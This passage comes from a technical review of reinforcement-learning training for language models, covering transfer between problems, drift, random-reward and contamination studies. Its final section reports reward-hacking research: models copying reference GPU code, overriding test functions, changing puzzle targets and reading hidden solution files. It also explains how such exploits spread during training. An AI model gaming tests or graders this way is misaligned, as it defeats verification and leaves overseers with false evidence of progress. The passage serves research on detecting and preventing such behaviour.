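Even the smallest difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the theorems are independent, the standard deviation of the difference is at most about 54, which it reaches when all the theorems have the same chance of being solved. Length limits can't explain much either, since more than 99.5% of responses fit within the limit. The modified runs also used a stronger penalty for moving away from the base model, so the extra gain is not due to the listed changes alone.

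The choice of theorems made transfer more likely. He et al. used theorems that a compute-heavy search had already proved, so few were too hard for the model, and the base model solved 80% of them in 32 attempts. The 153 is also a net figure, so the trained model may have missed some theorems that the base model solved.

With longer training, the base model can end up solving more questions than the training run. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B on two sets of mathematics problems, making many passes over each set with 16 rollouts per question each time. They compared the number of questions the run had solved so far with the number the base model solved using the same number of samples. The run was ahead at the start, but it found new solutions at a declining rate and fell behind.

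Song and colleagues attribute the early lead to the model quickly converging on the right answers to easy questions. But a question counts as solved from its first success, so getting better at it afterwards can't add to the count. The early lead is therefore better evidence of helpful transfer (or drift) than they suggest, and it is consistent with the single-pass result for theorems.

Song and colleagues attribute the later deficit to a loss of variety. On questions that were still unsolved, the model had given fewer different final answers during training than the base model gave with the same number of samples. These questions had no reward gradient, so the narrowing must have spread from elsewhere. They argue that when a model's answers to solved questions become less varied, its answers to unsolved ones do too. If the answer it settles on is wrong, additional attempts mostly repeat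 the mistake.

Song and colleagues tested a remedy that favors rare answers by adding a bonus of 1/√n to a response's reward, where n is the number of times the run has already sampled that final answer for the question. The bonus differs between wrong answers, so it gives failed groups a gradient. With it, the model solved more questions during training, which supports the idea that the loss of variety had been preventing first successes. The bonus did not reliably improve test accuracy. They suspect that revisiting answers already known to be wrong hurts generalization.

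### Ray interference

Training on easy problems can slow learning on hard ones even when the model could learn both. The gradient of a prompt's success rate p is roughly proportional to p, so a mixed run starts by improving on the problems the model can already solve. If those updates lower p on a hard problem, its gradient gets even smaller. In the opposed case of the two-prompt example, mastering the easy prompt multiplies the number of attempts needed for a first success on the hard one by about 16. Qu and colleagues call this ray interference, a term Schaul and colleagues introduced in 2019 for plateaus in reinforcement learning.

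Qu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on their 256 hard problems, with and without easier ones. The base model solved the "easy" problems in the equal-size mixture about 30% of the time.

| Training problems | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% |
| 256 hard | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% | 57.2% |
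| 256 hard, about 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% |

Mixing in easy problems improved results on AIME but worsened them on the hard set. With the smaller mixture, pass@32 on the hard problems rose faster at first than with hard problems alone, but leveled off at a lower value. Replacing the easy problems with even easier ones, which the base model solved about 60% of the time, left more hard problems unsolved.

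Every mixture beat the base model on hard problems but did worse than training on the hard problems alone. This could be partly because hard problems make up a smaller share of each batch, about a fifth in the largest mixture. That would fit the last row, where pass@16 is no lower than with 256 easy problems but pass@1 is much lower. The model may have found solutions to about as many hard problems but had fewer rollouts in which to reinforce them. The 1,000 easy problems did much less damage when hints from written solutions gave the hard problems a steadier source of reward, lowering pass@1 only from 15.5% to 14.0%.

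To isolate interference, Qu and colleagues trained on one hard problem and one easy problem. They compared two easy problems of similar difficulty, one with text very similar to the hard problem's and one with very different text, as measured by text embeddings. The dissimilar problem substantially slowed learning on the hard one. Their account of the similar problem is inconsistent. They write in the main text that it slightly sped up learning, but in a figure caption that the hard problem took many more steps than it did alone. The time to a first success depends heavily on luck, so an experiment with one hard problem is weak evidence about how large these effects usually are.

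In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) looked for interference in full-scale training on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Computing the tangent kernel for a large model takes too much compute, so they measured its effects instead. They collected four responses from the base model for each training prompt and tracked how each update changed the log-probability of the correct ones, including those for prompts outside the current batch. These probabilities fell during training, and faster later in the run. Pass@256, averaged over four benchmarks, dropped below the base model's after about 300 steps, while pass@1 kept rising.

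The log-probability of an old solution can fall without the model getting worse at the problem. The model may have switched to a different correct solution, or to the same one worded differently. Average accuracy was rising at the time. Nguyen and colleagues do find that, between pairs of checkpoints, larger falls in log-probability accompany larger losses in pass@128. But pairs from the same run overlap, so they aren't independent, and two quantities that both decline during training will correlate even if neither causes the other.

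Their most concrete example involves Qwen2.5-Math models, which sometimes solve problems by writing code and sometimes by reasoning in plain language. Plain language was initially more accurate on the training problems, and training made it increasingly dominant. This preference carried over to the Minerva benchmark, where the model stopped using code even though code had been more accurate there. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, pass@1 on Minerva rose from 16.8% to 24.0% while pass@256 fell from 70.7% to 65.1%.

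Nguyen and colleagues propose leaving out the problems that the model already solves when it always picks the most probable token. Their method, SELF, also adds a penalty for forgetting the base model's responses. They tested three models on four benchmarks. When given many attempts, models trained with GRPO scored below the base model in ten of the twelve cases, while those trained with SELF scored above the base model in nine. The experiment changes both the choice of problems and the penalty, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from removing easy problems.

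### Moving the training set along with the model

If only problems of a suitable difficulty help, the training set should change as the model improves. Cai and colleagues tested such a curriculum in 2026 on five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, the current model first attempted each problem 256 times to find out which ones it could solve. A stronger teacher model then wrote solutions to 20 problems near the limit of the model's ability, half of them unsolved in 256 attempts, and the model learned to imitate those solutions. Finally, the model trained with GRPO on a range of difficulties chosen to include many problems that it solved on some attempts but not others.

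Averaged over models and three benchmarks, the curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary GRPO lowered it by 0.5. Counting each problem once per model, the base models had failed 538 test problems in all 256 attempts, and the trained models solved 226 of these. The number of unsolved problems fell only to 350, because the trained models failed 38 problems that the base models had solved.

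The counts are not entirely reliable. The paper lists 86 unsolved problems for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but its pass@256 scores imply 53. The researchers selected the 538 because the base models had failed on them, so fresh samples from those models would also have solved some. Some baselines also look suspiciously low. For example, a reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 scored 0% on AIME 2024 in one attempt. A token limit may have cut off many responses, in which case shorter responses could account for some of the gain.

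The model received no reward on the test problems during training, so any real gain on them carried over from other problems. But because training also used the teacher's solutions, we can't tell how much of that gain came from reward. Adding a small amount of outside help to GRPO may widen coverage where GRPO alone did not, but the curriculum doesn't test whether reward on easier problems can do this by itself.

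### When easier problems help

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments compare training with different things.

| Source of reward | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Five-by-five graphs only | Base model | About 65% on large graphs, up from zero |
| Other theorems, one pass (He and colleagues) | Base model, equal sampling | More theorems solved |
| Other questions, many passes (Song and colleagues) | Base model, equal sampling | More solved early, fewer later |
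| Easy and hard problems (Qu and colleagues) | Base model | Better on hard problems |
| Easy and hard problems (Qu and colleagues) | Training on hard problems only | Worse on hard problems |
| Mathematics training set (Nguyen and colleagues) | Base model, 256 attempts at test problems | Worse after about 300 steps |

The benefit of easy problems also depends on whether the model can ever solve the hard ones without them. On the large graphs, training without easier ones never produced a reward, so any progress had to come from transfer. The hard mathematics problems had an average success rate of 0.6%, high enough for some to get a lucky first success and then a gradient of their own. Easy problems could add less there, and they used rollouts that could have gone to the hard problems.

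The most plausible explanation for the rest is that easier problems help when solving them requires what the hard ones need. In terms of the kernel, rewarded responses to the easy problem must share steps with correct solutions to the hard one, and failed responses must lack those steps. The graph experiments fit this explanation well. Searching two branches is part of searching ten, but a model that always stops after two gets full reward on the easy graphs and fails on the large ones. Difficulty alone is therefore a poor guide to which easy problems will help. Qu and colleagues chose their larger sets of easy problems by success rate, which does not ensure that they required the same skills as the hard set.

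The benefit of transfer also seems to depend on training time. Transfer helped early in both comparisons with equal sampling, and Qu and colleagues' smaller mixture also led at first. This may be because training first improves skills that nearly every problem needs, such as careful arithmetic, and later narrows the model to its most successful approach. That narrowing would help on problems where the usual approach works and hurt on problems that need an unusual one. It would also explain why standard GRPO solved more theorems during training with 32 attempts each but did worse than the base model on held-out theorems when both had hundreds of attempts. Problems that the model solves only once in hundreds of attempts are more likely to need an unusual approach.

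Both explanations remain conjectures. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* presents skill learning as a belief about why its mixtures worked, and its experiments cover one model and one type of puzzle. None of these studies measured the tangent kernel between easy and hard problems in a large model and then checked whether its sign predicted transfer. Li and colleagues list similar measurements on a real language model as future work. Until someone makes them, researchers will mostly be deciding which problems involve "the same skill" after seeing which ones helped.

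A more practical test for a never-solved prompt is to repeat the run without it. If the model's success rate on the prompt still rises, the improvement did not require reward on that prompt. This is in effect what happened with the model trained only on five-by-five graphs. The test needs many samples from both the base model and the new one. It also does not distinguish learning on other prompts from drift, because both can still occur when one prompt is removed. Separating them requires a run in which reward does not depend on whether answers are correct.

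## Drift: changes that do not depend on which answers were right

Training changes the model through rewards for right answers, but also through penalties, limits and numerical side effects that do not depend on which answers were right. These alter the same parameters the model uses to answer unsolved prompts, so they could lead to a first success, as could luck or learning from other prompts.

### What counts as drift

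For plain gradient steps, a small update changes the log of the success probability p on a prompt by about

Δ log p ≈ ∇ log p · (g_own + g_other + d)

g_own is the part of the step that comes from reward on the prompt itself, and g_other is the part that comes from reward on other prompts. The remainder, d, would be the same if the verifier had accepted different rollouts, and the change it causes is called drift. When every rollout fails, g_own is zero under GRPO, so only g_other and d can change p. This split applies to one step at a time. Over a whole run the terms interact, because a penalty for leaving the base model has no effect until something else has moved the model.

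Some papers use "drift" for any change in the policy. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy drifting from the version that generated the rollouts, whatever caused the change. In that sense, learning from other prompts is also drift.

If coin flips decide the rewards, all of the change is drift in the narrow sense. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that replacing the verifier then does not change the distribution of the whole run, because no update uses the verifier's output. With sixteen attempts per prompt, the flips all agree only about 0.003% of the time, so nearly every prompt gets a gradient, including those on which every attempt is wrong, which get none in an ordinary run.

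### Penalties and bonuses

The KL penalty, which still acts on an all-failure group, pulls the model back toward the reference. Agrawal and colleagues warn that this can cause "unlearning on hard prompts". In the two-prompt example, a full return to the base model would cancel the hard prompt's gain in the aligned case and its loss in the opposed one. The penalty can therefore undo harm, or undo helpful transfer, but it can't supply an ability that the base model lacked. (A pull on one prompt could happen to raise p on another above its starting value, since they share parameters, but nothing makes that likely.)

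An entropy bonus makes rare tokens more likely. Whether that helps depends on how much of the solution the model already gets right. Suppose a correct solution needs one token with probability 0.001, which carries the key idea, and 300 others with probability 0.99 each. Its total probability is about 0.00005. If the bonus doubles the rare token's probability but lowers the others to 0.98, the total falls to about 0.000005, a tenth of what it was. This fits the experiments by Qu and colleagues, in which an entropy bonus did not make noticeably more hard problems solvable.

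Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, regardless of which answers were correct. The fraction removed is the learning rate times a decay coefficient. *Prompt Replay* (Baroian and Berger, 2026) uses a typical learning rate of 10⁻⁶. With a coefficient of 0.1, a thousand steps would shrink the weights by 0.01%. Some runs, including Chaudhry's, freeze the original weights and train only small added matrices. In those runs, decay would shrink the added matrices and pull the model back toward the base model, much as the KL penalty does.

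### Momentum after the gradient is gone

The optimizer AdamW moves the parameters along a running average of recent gradients, so they keep moving after the gradient reaches zero. With the usual setting, the average keeps 90% of its size at each step without a gradient, so 35% of it is left after ten steps. The extra movement eventually adds up to about nine times the last ordinary step.

*ANCORA* (2026), which describes a self-play training method, calls this momentum drift. It argues that the drift moves the model away from valid outputs, so successes become rarer and the stretches without a gradient grow longer.

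Most of this is not drift by the definition above, because the running average consists of earlier reward gradients, which depended on which rollouts were right. On a never-solved prompt, the running average applies the effect of other prompts a few steps late. It also matters less in large batches, where the gradient is rarely zero. In *ANCORA*'s example, a sample is valid with probability 1/256, so 97% of groups of eight contain no valid sample, but all 64 groups in a batch would fail only about 13% of the time.

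### Clipping and mismatched copies of the model

GRPO's clipping rule can push the model in a consistent direction even when the rewards are random. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it. A positive advantage stops pushing the token's probability up once ρ exceeds 1.2, and a negative advantage stops pushing it down once ρ falls below 0.8. If the advantages are random, the upward and downward pushes cancel on average while ρ is between these limits, but only downward pushes remain above 1.2 and only upward pushes remain below 0.8.

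This is lopsided for very likely tokens. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, point out that a token with probability 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which it can never reach, so it can receive the extra upward pushes but never the downward ones. A token at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6 and can receive both. This biases the model toward what it already tends to write, which on a never-solved prompt is usually a wrong answer.

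The bias multiplies the advantage, so an all-failure group in an ordinary run produces no bias. The bias can affect a never-solved prompt only through updates on other prompts. It also requires ρ to differ from 1, so it never arises in a run that makes a single update per batch of rollouts.

Drift may also come from a mismatch between two copies of the model. Many systems generate rollouts with one program and compute gradients with another, and rounding or slightly outdated weights can make the two assign different probabilities to the same token. Training then averages over the wrong distribution. Truncated importance sampling, which Baroian and Berger include in their objective, reweights tokens by the ratio of the two probabilities and caps that ratio. Like the clipping bias, the mismatch has no effect when all advantages are zero. In mixed groups it distorts what the model learns from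 reward, so it affects a never-solved prompt mainly through errors in what the model learns from other prompts.

### Answer format and length

Learned formatting can produce first successes, but it is only sometimes drift. Suppose the model reaches the right answer with probability a, and writes it in a form the verifier accepts with probability f. If the two are independent, then

p = a f

Better formatting can multiply p by at most 1/f. If f starts at 1%, p can rise as much as a hundredfold, and a prompt that looked impossible may start to yield successes. If f starts at 77%, the share of Chaudhry's base-model responses that had an explicit answer line, p can rise by at most about 30%. If a is zero, better formatting produces successes only through lucky guesses.

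In an ordinary run, the model usually learns the format through cross-prompt generalization, because well-formatted answers to other prompts earn reward. A separate reward for formatting, given to right and wrong answers alike, causes drift.

Response length can also change through either drift or generalization. A penalty on all long responses causes drift, while a shift toward lengths that succeed more often on other prompts is generalization. In Chaudhry's experiment, the base model hit the token limit on 4.3% of test problems. It did so on 4.7% after training with random rewards, and on 6.7% after the matching run with correct rewards. The longer responses seem to have come mostly from rewarding correctness.

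### Random rewards on Qwen models

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported the best-known evidence that drift can improve a model. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, with GRPO and gave each response a reward of 1 with probability one half. After 300 steps, its accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by 29.1 points, rewarding any response that contained a boxed answer raised it by 13.8, and rewarding answers that matched a wrong label raised it by 24.1.

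Changing the probability of a reward to 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001 also led to gains of 15 to 20 points. With a probability of 0, every group in the run failed and the model didn't change, so nothing else in the training setup moved it noticeably.

Much of the improvement came from the model writing Python code more often. Before training, it did so in 65% of its responses, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output itself. Its accuracy was 61% with code and 28% without. Random rewards raised the share of responses with code to over 95%. Averaged over the different rewards, 58% of the total gain came from problems on which the model switched from plain language to code. Shao and colleagues also raised accuracy by 15 points without training the model, by making it begin with a sentence announcing that it would use Python.

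Shao and colleagues proposed clipping bias as the mechanism behind the gains from random rewards. When they disabled clipping in any of three ways, random rewards gave no reliable improvement over 650 steps, though individual runs sometimes rose or fell a lot by chance. The first version of the paper left the exact mechanism to future work, but the abstract of the February 2026 revision gives clipping bias as the explanation. The researchers now add that such gains need not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

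The effect depended heavily on the model. Llama and OLMo2 models mostly did not improve with random rewards, and some got worse. Baroian and Berger also found signs of the effect in a smaller Qwen2.5-Math model. They warn against testing new training methods on that family alone.

### The contamination reply

Wu and colleagues argue that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen the test problems during pretraining. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, and it answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems correctly. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, Qwen's figures dropped to 0% and 2%. If the model has memorized an answer, training only has to make the model more likely to output it.

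They also found that the starting score was misleadingly low, because the untrained model did much better without the official chat template, the standard text that surrounds each question. Training with the template largely brought the model up to that level.

To rule out memorized answers, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps, using 700 problems for training and 300 for testing. Accurate rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B steadily until it beat the base model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on the 5-step problems, and these mostly vanished at 10 steps. The comparison is imperfect because the accurate reward gave partial credit for close answers, while the random reward was a coin flip. Still, the large gains from random rewards on MATH-500 did not carry over to this new task.

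Data from Shao and colleagues support the same conclusion. Training with random rewards raised the model's score on AIME 2024 by 10.2 points. On AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the model's training data ended, rewards other than the correct one changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

### Gains that contamination does not explain

Chen and colleagues dispute both explanations. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards often improved accuracy without clipping and sometimes reduced it with clipping, the opposite of what the clipping explanation predicts. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the ordinary update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This ratio doesn't rule out the clipping explanation, because with random rewards the ordinary update is noise, which grows with the square root of the number of steps, while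 a consistent bias grows in proportion to the number of steps. If the correction always pointed the same way, its total would match the accumulated noise after about 17², or 290, steps.

They also report that a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before training became unstable. They say that model's predecessors were contaminated too. Their evidence that contamination doesn't explain the gains is that a smaller, possibly contaminated Qwen model gained less. This shows that contamination isn't enough to produce the gains, but it could still have contributed to them.

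Their alternative explanation is that strong models lose less from misplaced rewards. Suppose n of the G answers in a group are correct. Accurate rewards would give those answers a total advantage of n(G − n)/G, and coin-flip rewards remove all of it on average. The loss is small for strong models because n is close to G, but the correct answers still get no advantage on average, however strong the model is. The formula helps explain why results fluctuate less at high accuracy, but not why they improve. On a never-solved prompt, n is zero, so there is no advantage to lose or gain. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on hard AIME problems with random rewards, its accuracy fluctuated without meaningful improvement.

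The strongest evidence against a pure contamination account comes from Mao and colleagues, who used newly generated arithmetic word problems. They took checkpoints saved during OLMo-2-7B's original training and trained them further with random or correct rewards. The checkpoint from the end of general pretraining initially solved 2.5% of the problems. Random rewards added 4.3 points on average, and correct rewards added 79.5. A checkpoint from early in the next phase, which used more carefully selected data, started at 13.5%. Random rewards added 26.8 points on average, and four of the eight runs reached 59% to 77.5%. However, across the twelve checkpoints from that phase, the average change from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three checkpoints.

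They then trained both checkpoints on identical stored rollouts with identical random rewards, 16 times for each combination.

| Source of the rollouts | Model trained | Starting accuracy | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
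| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from the same data, so the quality of the rollouts can't be the whole explanation. But the gains were uneven. In the second row, the best run gained 66.5 points, over 90% of the total gain across all 16 runs. A low starting point also makes a positive average more likely, since a model at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but gain up to 86.5.

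In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to show reasoning and put the answer on a final line. Training on these prompts with random rewards raised one checkpoint's accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The training prompts contained no problems to solve, so the model more likely became better at using arithmetic it already knew than at arithmetic itself. The same may be true of the lucky runs. Mao and colleagues accept that the mechanism may be this superficial.

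*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, calls the cause of the gains an open question, because the studies it compares used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

### Control runs with many attempts per problem

Most of these results measure single-attempt accuracy, which can rise without any new problem becoming solvable. Chaudhry's comparison of GRPO with rejection sampling also measured success over many attempts for its two control runs, which both used the same 100 prompts of mixed difficulty. One run rewarded responses at random, and the other rewarded any response that stated a final answer within the token limit.

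| Reward | Most probable token at each step | Average over sampled attempts | At least one success in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 67.3% | 42.5% | 98.0% |
| Random | 47.7% | 33.6% | 91.0% |
| Stating a final answer | 63.7% | 60.3% | 94.0% |
| Correct answer | 78.8% | 77.1% | 96.3% |

Random rewards made the model worse on every measure. The run had no KL penalty or weight decay, and it made only one update per batch, so clipping never took effect. The noise in the rewards must have caused the damage through the optimizer's updates.

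The format reward made sampled answers much more accurate but did not help when the model always took the most probable token. On GSM8K, it reached 93.2%, similar to 92.7% with the correct reward and up from 88.0% for the base model. Better-formed answers could therefore account for a good part of the improvement in sampled accuracy in an ordinary run.

Neither control widened the range of problems the model could solve, but the base model had left few problems unsolved, and each control was run only once.

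### How many first successes drift explains

Researchers have shown that drift can make a model use its existing abilities more often, but so far not that it produces solutions to problems on which the base model failed hundreds of times. The random-reward studies don't examine such problems separately, and Mao and colleagues leave the effect on pass@k to future work. On a never-solved prompt, drift is most plausible as the source of a first success when the base model was close to succeeding but used the wrong format, ran out of tokens or defaulted to a poor approach.

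Drift without direction could still matter across a large dataset. Suppose 10,000 prompts each have a success probability of p = 0.0001 and get 32 rollouts. If nothing changes, about 32 of the prompts will yield at least one success. If random changes make half the prompts ten times easier and the other half ten times harder, the expected number rises to about 159, because the easier prompts gain far more successes than the harder ones can lose. Real changes are probably less balanced, since there are many more ways to spoil a long solution than to improve it.

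A direct test would repeat the comparison that He and colleagues made with Lean theorems, but with random rewards. The verifier would record which theorems the model proved, without affecting training. If the trained model proved more distinct theorems than the base model did with the same number of samples, the difference would be due to drift. Subtracting that difference from the surplus in an ordinary run would show roughly how much of the surplus came from other prompts. The result would be only approximate because random rewards add noise on the prompts where ordinary GRPO has no reward gradient.

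## Exploits on problems the model cannot solve

Luck, learning from other prompts and drift can each produce an exploit as well as a valid solution. Training favors exploits on never-solved prompts because no valid solutions compete with them there.

### Competition between exploits and solutions

On a prompt that the model often solves, an exploit is one accepted response among several. If a group of 16 contains eight valid solutions and one exploit, each of these nine accepted responses has an advantage of 0.88, so the exploit gets a ninth of the total upward push. If the exploit is the only accepted response, it has an advantage of 3.87, like any lone success, and gets the whole upward push.

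Competition also affects where training ends up. Li and colleagues give a formula for two accepted responses to the same prompt, with probabilities π₁ and π₂, when each response has its own parameter. The log of their ratio changes at a rate proportional to

(π₁ − π₂)(1 − V)

where V is the pass rate, the total probability of all accepted responses. The more common response therefore pulls further ahead, and the gap almost stops growing once V is close to 1.

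A toy model with one valid solution, one exploit and one failure shows the effect. The table tracks this model as it follows the exact gradient until its pass rate reaches 99%.

| Valid solution, before | Exploit, before | Valid solution, after | Exploit, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1% | 98.8% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% | 98.9% |
| 0% | 1% | 0% | 99% |

In the first row, training makes the exploit rarer even though the verifier accepts it every time. In the second row, the model could have learned the valid solution, but the exploit was ten times as common and became dominant.

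Even before training, exploits make up a larger share of accepted responses on hard prompts than on easy ones. With the starting probabilities above, the exploit accounts for 3% of accepted responses in the first row, 91% in the second and all in the third. These figures assume that the exploit works equally often on easy and hard prompts. That is reasonable for code that overwrites the tests, but less so for a nearly correct program that passes weak tests, because a model writes fewer nearly correct programs for hard problems.

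### Copied GPU code

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, describe exploits taking over in this way while they trained models to write GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy computation on graphics chips. Each of the 180 training tasks supplied a working reference program in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library. The model had to write a faster version in CUDA, a lower-level language. An incorrect kernel scored 0, and a correct one scored

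0.3 + (running time of the reference) / (running time of the kernel)

Their early experiments used small models such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which often called the reference program instead of writing a kernel. Some responses copied the program, some wrapped it in error-catching code, and some inherited its methods.

Baronio and colleagues explain that when a model can't write correct kernels, exploits are probably the only responses that earn a positive reward, and normalizing the advantages then reinforces them disproportionately. They don't report in how many groups only exploits earned a positive reward. The 7-billion-parameter model failed to learn the task.

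The scoring rule probably made the problem worse, because it can reinforce a copy more strongly than a valid kernel. A copy runs about as fast as the reference, so it would score about 1.3, while a correct kernel that takes twice as long scores 0.8. In a group of 16 with one of each and 14 failures, the copy would have an advantage of 3.3 and the slow kernel 1.9.

The team first switched to a more capable base model, QwQ-32B, which could write correct kernels often enough to compete with the exploits. It still found a subtler exploit on tasks that required merging several operations into one kernel, where it merged the simple operations and left the compute-heavy ones, such as convolutions, in PyTorch. The team then gave a score of 0 to any response that used PyTorch's functional operators.

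Blocking an exploit on a never-solved prompt makes every attempt in the group fail again, so training no longer reinforces the exploit but still provides no gradient toward a valid solution. A stronger base model produces valid solutions that training can reinforce. The final model produced at least one correct kernel for 82% of new tasks, given 16 attempts with eight rounds of revision each, compared with 56% for QwQ-32B. Baronio and colleagues don't report exploit rates before and after each change, so we can't tell how much each remedy contributed.

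Partial credit can also be exploited. When they gave kernels credit for compiling or running, the model over-optimized for those steps, for example by writing kernels that compiled but weren't correct.

### A loophole open on every problem

Researchers measured how quickly an exploit can take over by training Qwen3-4B on medium and hard LeetCode problems, using GRPO with 16 rollouts per prompt. The grading program checked each solution by calling run_tests(). If the model's code defined its own run_tests(), that version replaced the real tests. The prompt named the function but didn't say that the model could replace it.

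| Model | Wrong solution accepted by its own tests | Correct solution that also replaced the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | about 0% | about 0% |
| Trained with the loophole closed | about 0% | not reported |
| Trained with the loophole open | about 79% | about 14% |

The exploit became common after 80 to 100 of the 200 training steps. A model trained with the loophole closed hardly ever used the exploit, so ordinary coding practice can't explain the change.

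By the end, the model was trying to replace the tests in about 93% of its responses, including on problems it could solve. A correct solution earns no extra reward once the tests are replaced, and in some runs the model later gave fewer correct solutions and more pure exploits. The training problems were all of medium or high difficulty, so the experiment doesn't show whether the exploit began on problems the model couldn't solve, or whether it would have spread more slowly on easier ones.

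The researchers also tried to stop the exploit with a detector that was always right. The final exploit rate was about 0% when they penalized exploits. When they only left exploits out of training, the rate still gradually rose to 0.9%, and attempts to replace the tests kept increasing.

This could be a selection effect. Suppose eight of 16 responses replace the tests and eight don't, and two in each half are correct. The detector removes the six wrong responses that replaced the tests. Among the ten that remain, both responses that replaced the tests earn reward, compared with two of the eight others. Replacing the tests now predicts reward, so training encourages it. A prompt the model never solves can't contribute to this effect, since removing its exploits leaves only failures. But the model can learn to replace tests from prompts it does solve, then do the same on prompts it can't.

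### Exploits and task difficulty

Harder tasks can also make a model more likely to attempt an exploit. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave five models text games with a simulated file system. The file system contained the game's source code, which had a deliberate bug, and a hidden file with the solution. A program recorded whenever a model used the bug or opened the hidden file, so the researchers didn't have to judge which responses were exploits.

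They tested three single-player games at five levels of difficulty. They made Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses, the Tower of Hanoi by adding disks, and the 15-puzzle by shuffling it more. For most models and games, exploits became more frequent with every increase in difficulty. More disks or shuffles make a game longer, which gives the model more turns to look through the files. But fewer guesses make Wordle shorter, so extra turns can't explain the rise there.

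Each combination of model, game and difficulty had only ten runs, so the overall trend is more reliable than any single rate. The results suggest that a model attempts more exploits on prompts where it struggles, which would make a first success by exploit more likely there. The researchers tested only finished models, so the results don't show how training changes the rate of exploit attempts.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern. They trained models on number puzzles with a loophole and then tested them on two sets of programming problems. The models saw up to three of the tests for each problem. Another language model judged whether a solution that passed those tests was a cheat, for example because it returned the expected outputs without computing them.

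| Trained model | Cheating on HumanEval | Cheating on LeetCode problems (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17% | 10% |

The percentages are shares of the solutions that passed the visible tests. Honest solutions should pass less often on harder problems, so a constant number of exploits would make up a larger share there. The share fell instead, which means exploits declined faster than honest passes as problems got harder.

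Khalifa and colleagues suggest that exploits are harder to carry out on the more complex problems. This is plausible, although copying expected outputs from visible tests shouldn't get much harder. The two benchmarks also differ in other ways, and the models had practiced their exploits on puzzles, not on these problems. The comparison weakens the case for a general rule that harder tasks lead to more exploits, but it doesn't test what happens when a model trains on prompts it can't solve.

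### Loopholes that models did not learn to use

Many models fail to learn an available exploit. In Countdown-Code, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. It returns two files, one with its answer and one with the test, and can edit both. It can earn reward by rewriting the test to accept anything, or by changing the target to a number it can reach.

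Khalifa and colleagues trained eight open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 4,000 puzzles, with 8 rollouts per prompt. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to exploit the loophole, while the other six got better at the puzzles.

The 3-billion-parameter model ended up using an exploit about 60% of the time, always by changing the target. In one example, it tried three expressions for the target 57, none of which worked, and then changed the target to 175, the value of its last expression. This fits the idea that models use exploits where honest attempts fail. The timing fits too, since exploits appeared in both models when their performance on the real task had stopped improving.

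*Investigating reward hacking*, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, describes a larger failure to produce exploits through training. The researchers built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of loophole, from inserting a particular comment to altering the data that the grader uses. The problem descriptions contained hints about the loopholes. The researchers trained Qwen3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, in many ways. The models learned the exploits very slowly or not at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for loopholes. Many of the programs that the researchers counted as exploits were honest attempts with bugs that the tests missed.

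EleutherAI also measured models' ability to find exploits separately from their tendency to try them. It trained models to imitate examples of 13 kinds of exploit, then tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of the problems, but Qwen3 exploited fewer than 5%. So a model may be able to exploit a verifier but almost never do so in its rollouts, which leaves GRPO little to reinforce.

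EleutherAI doesn't report results by problem difficulty, so its models may have been able to solve many of the problems honestly. Still, its results differ strikingly from those of the LeetCode experiment, which also used Qwen3 models. One possible reason is that the LeetCode loophole was the same on every problem, while EleutherAI's problems had many different loopholes.

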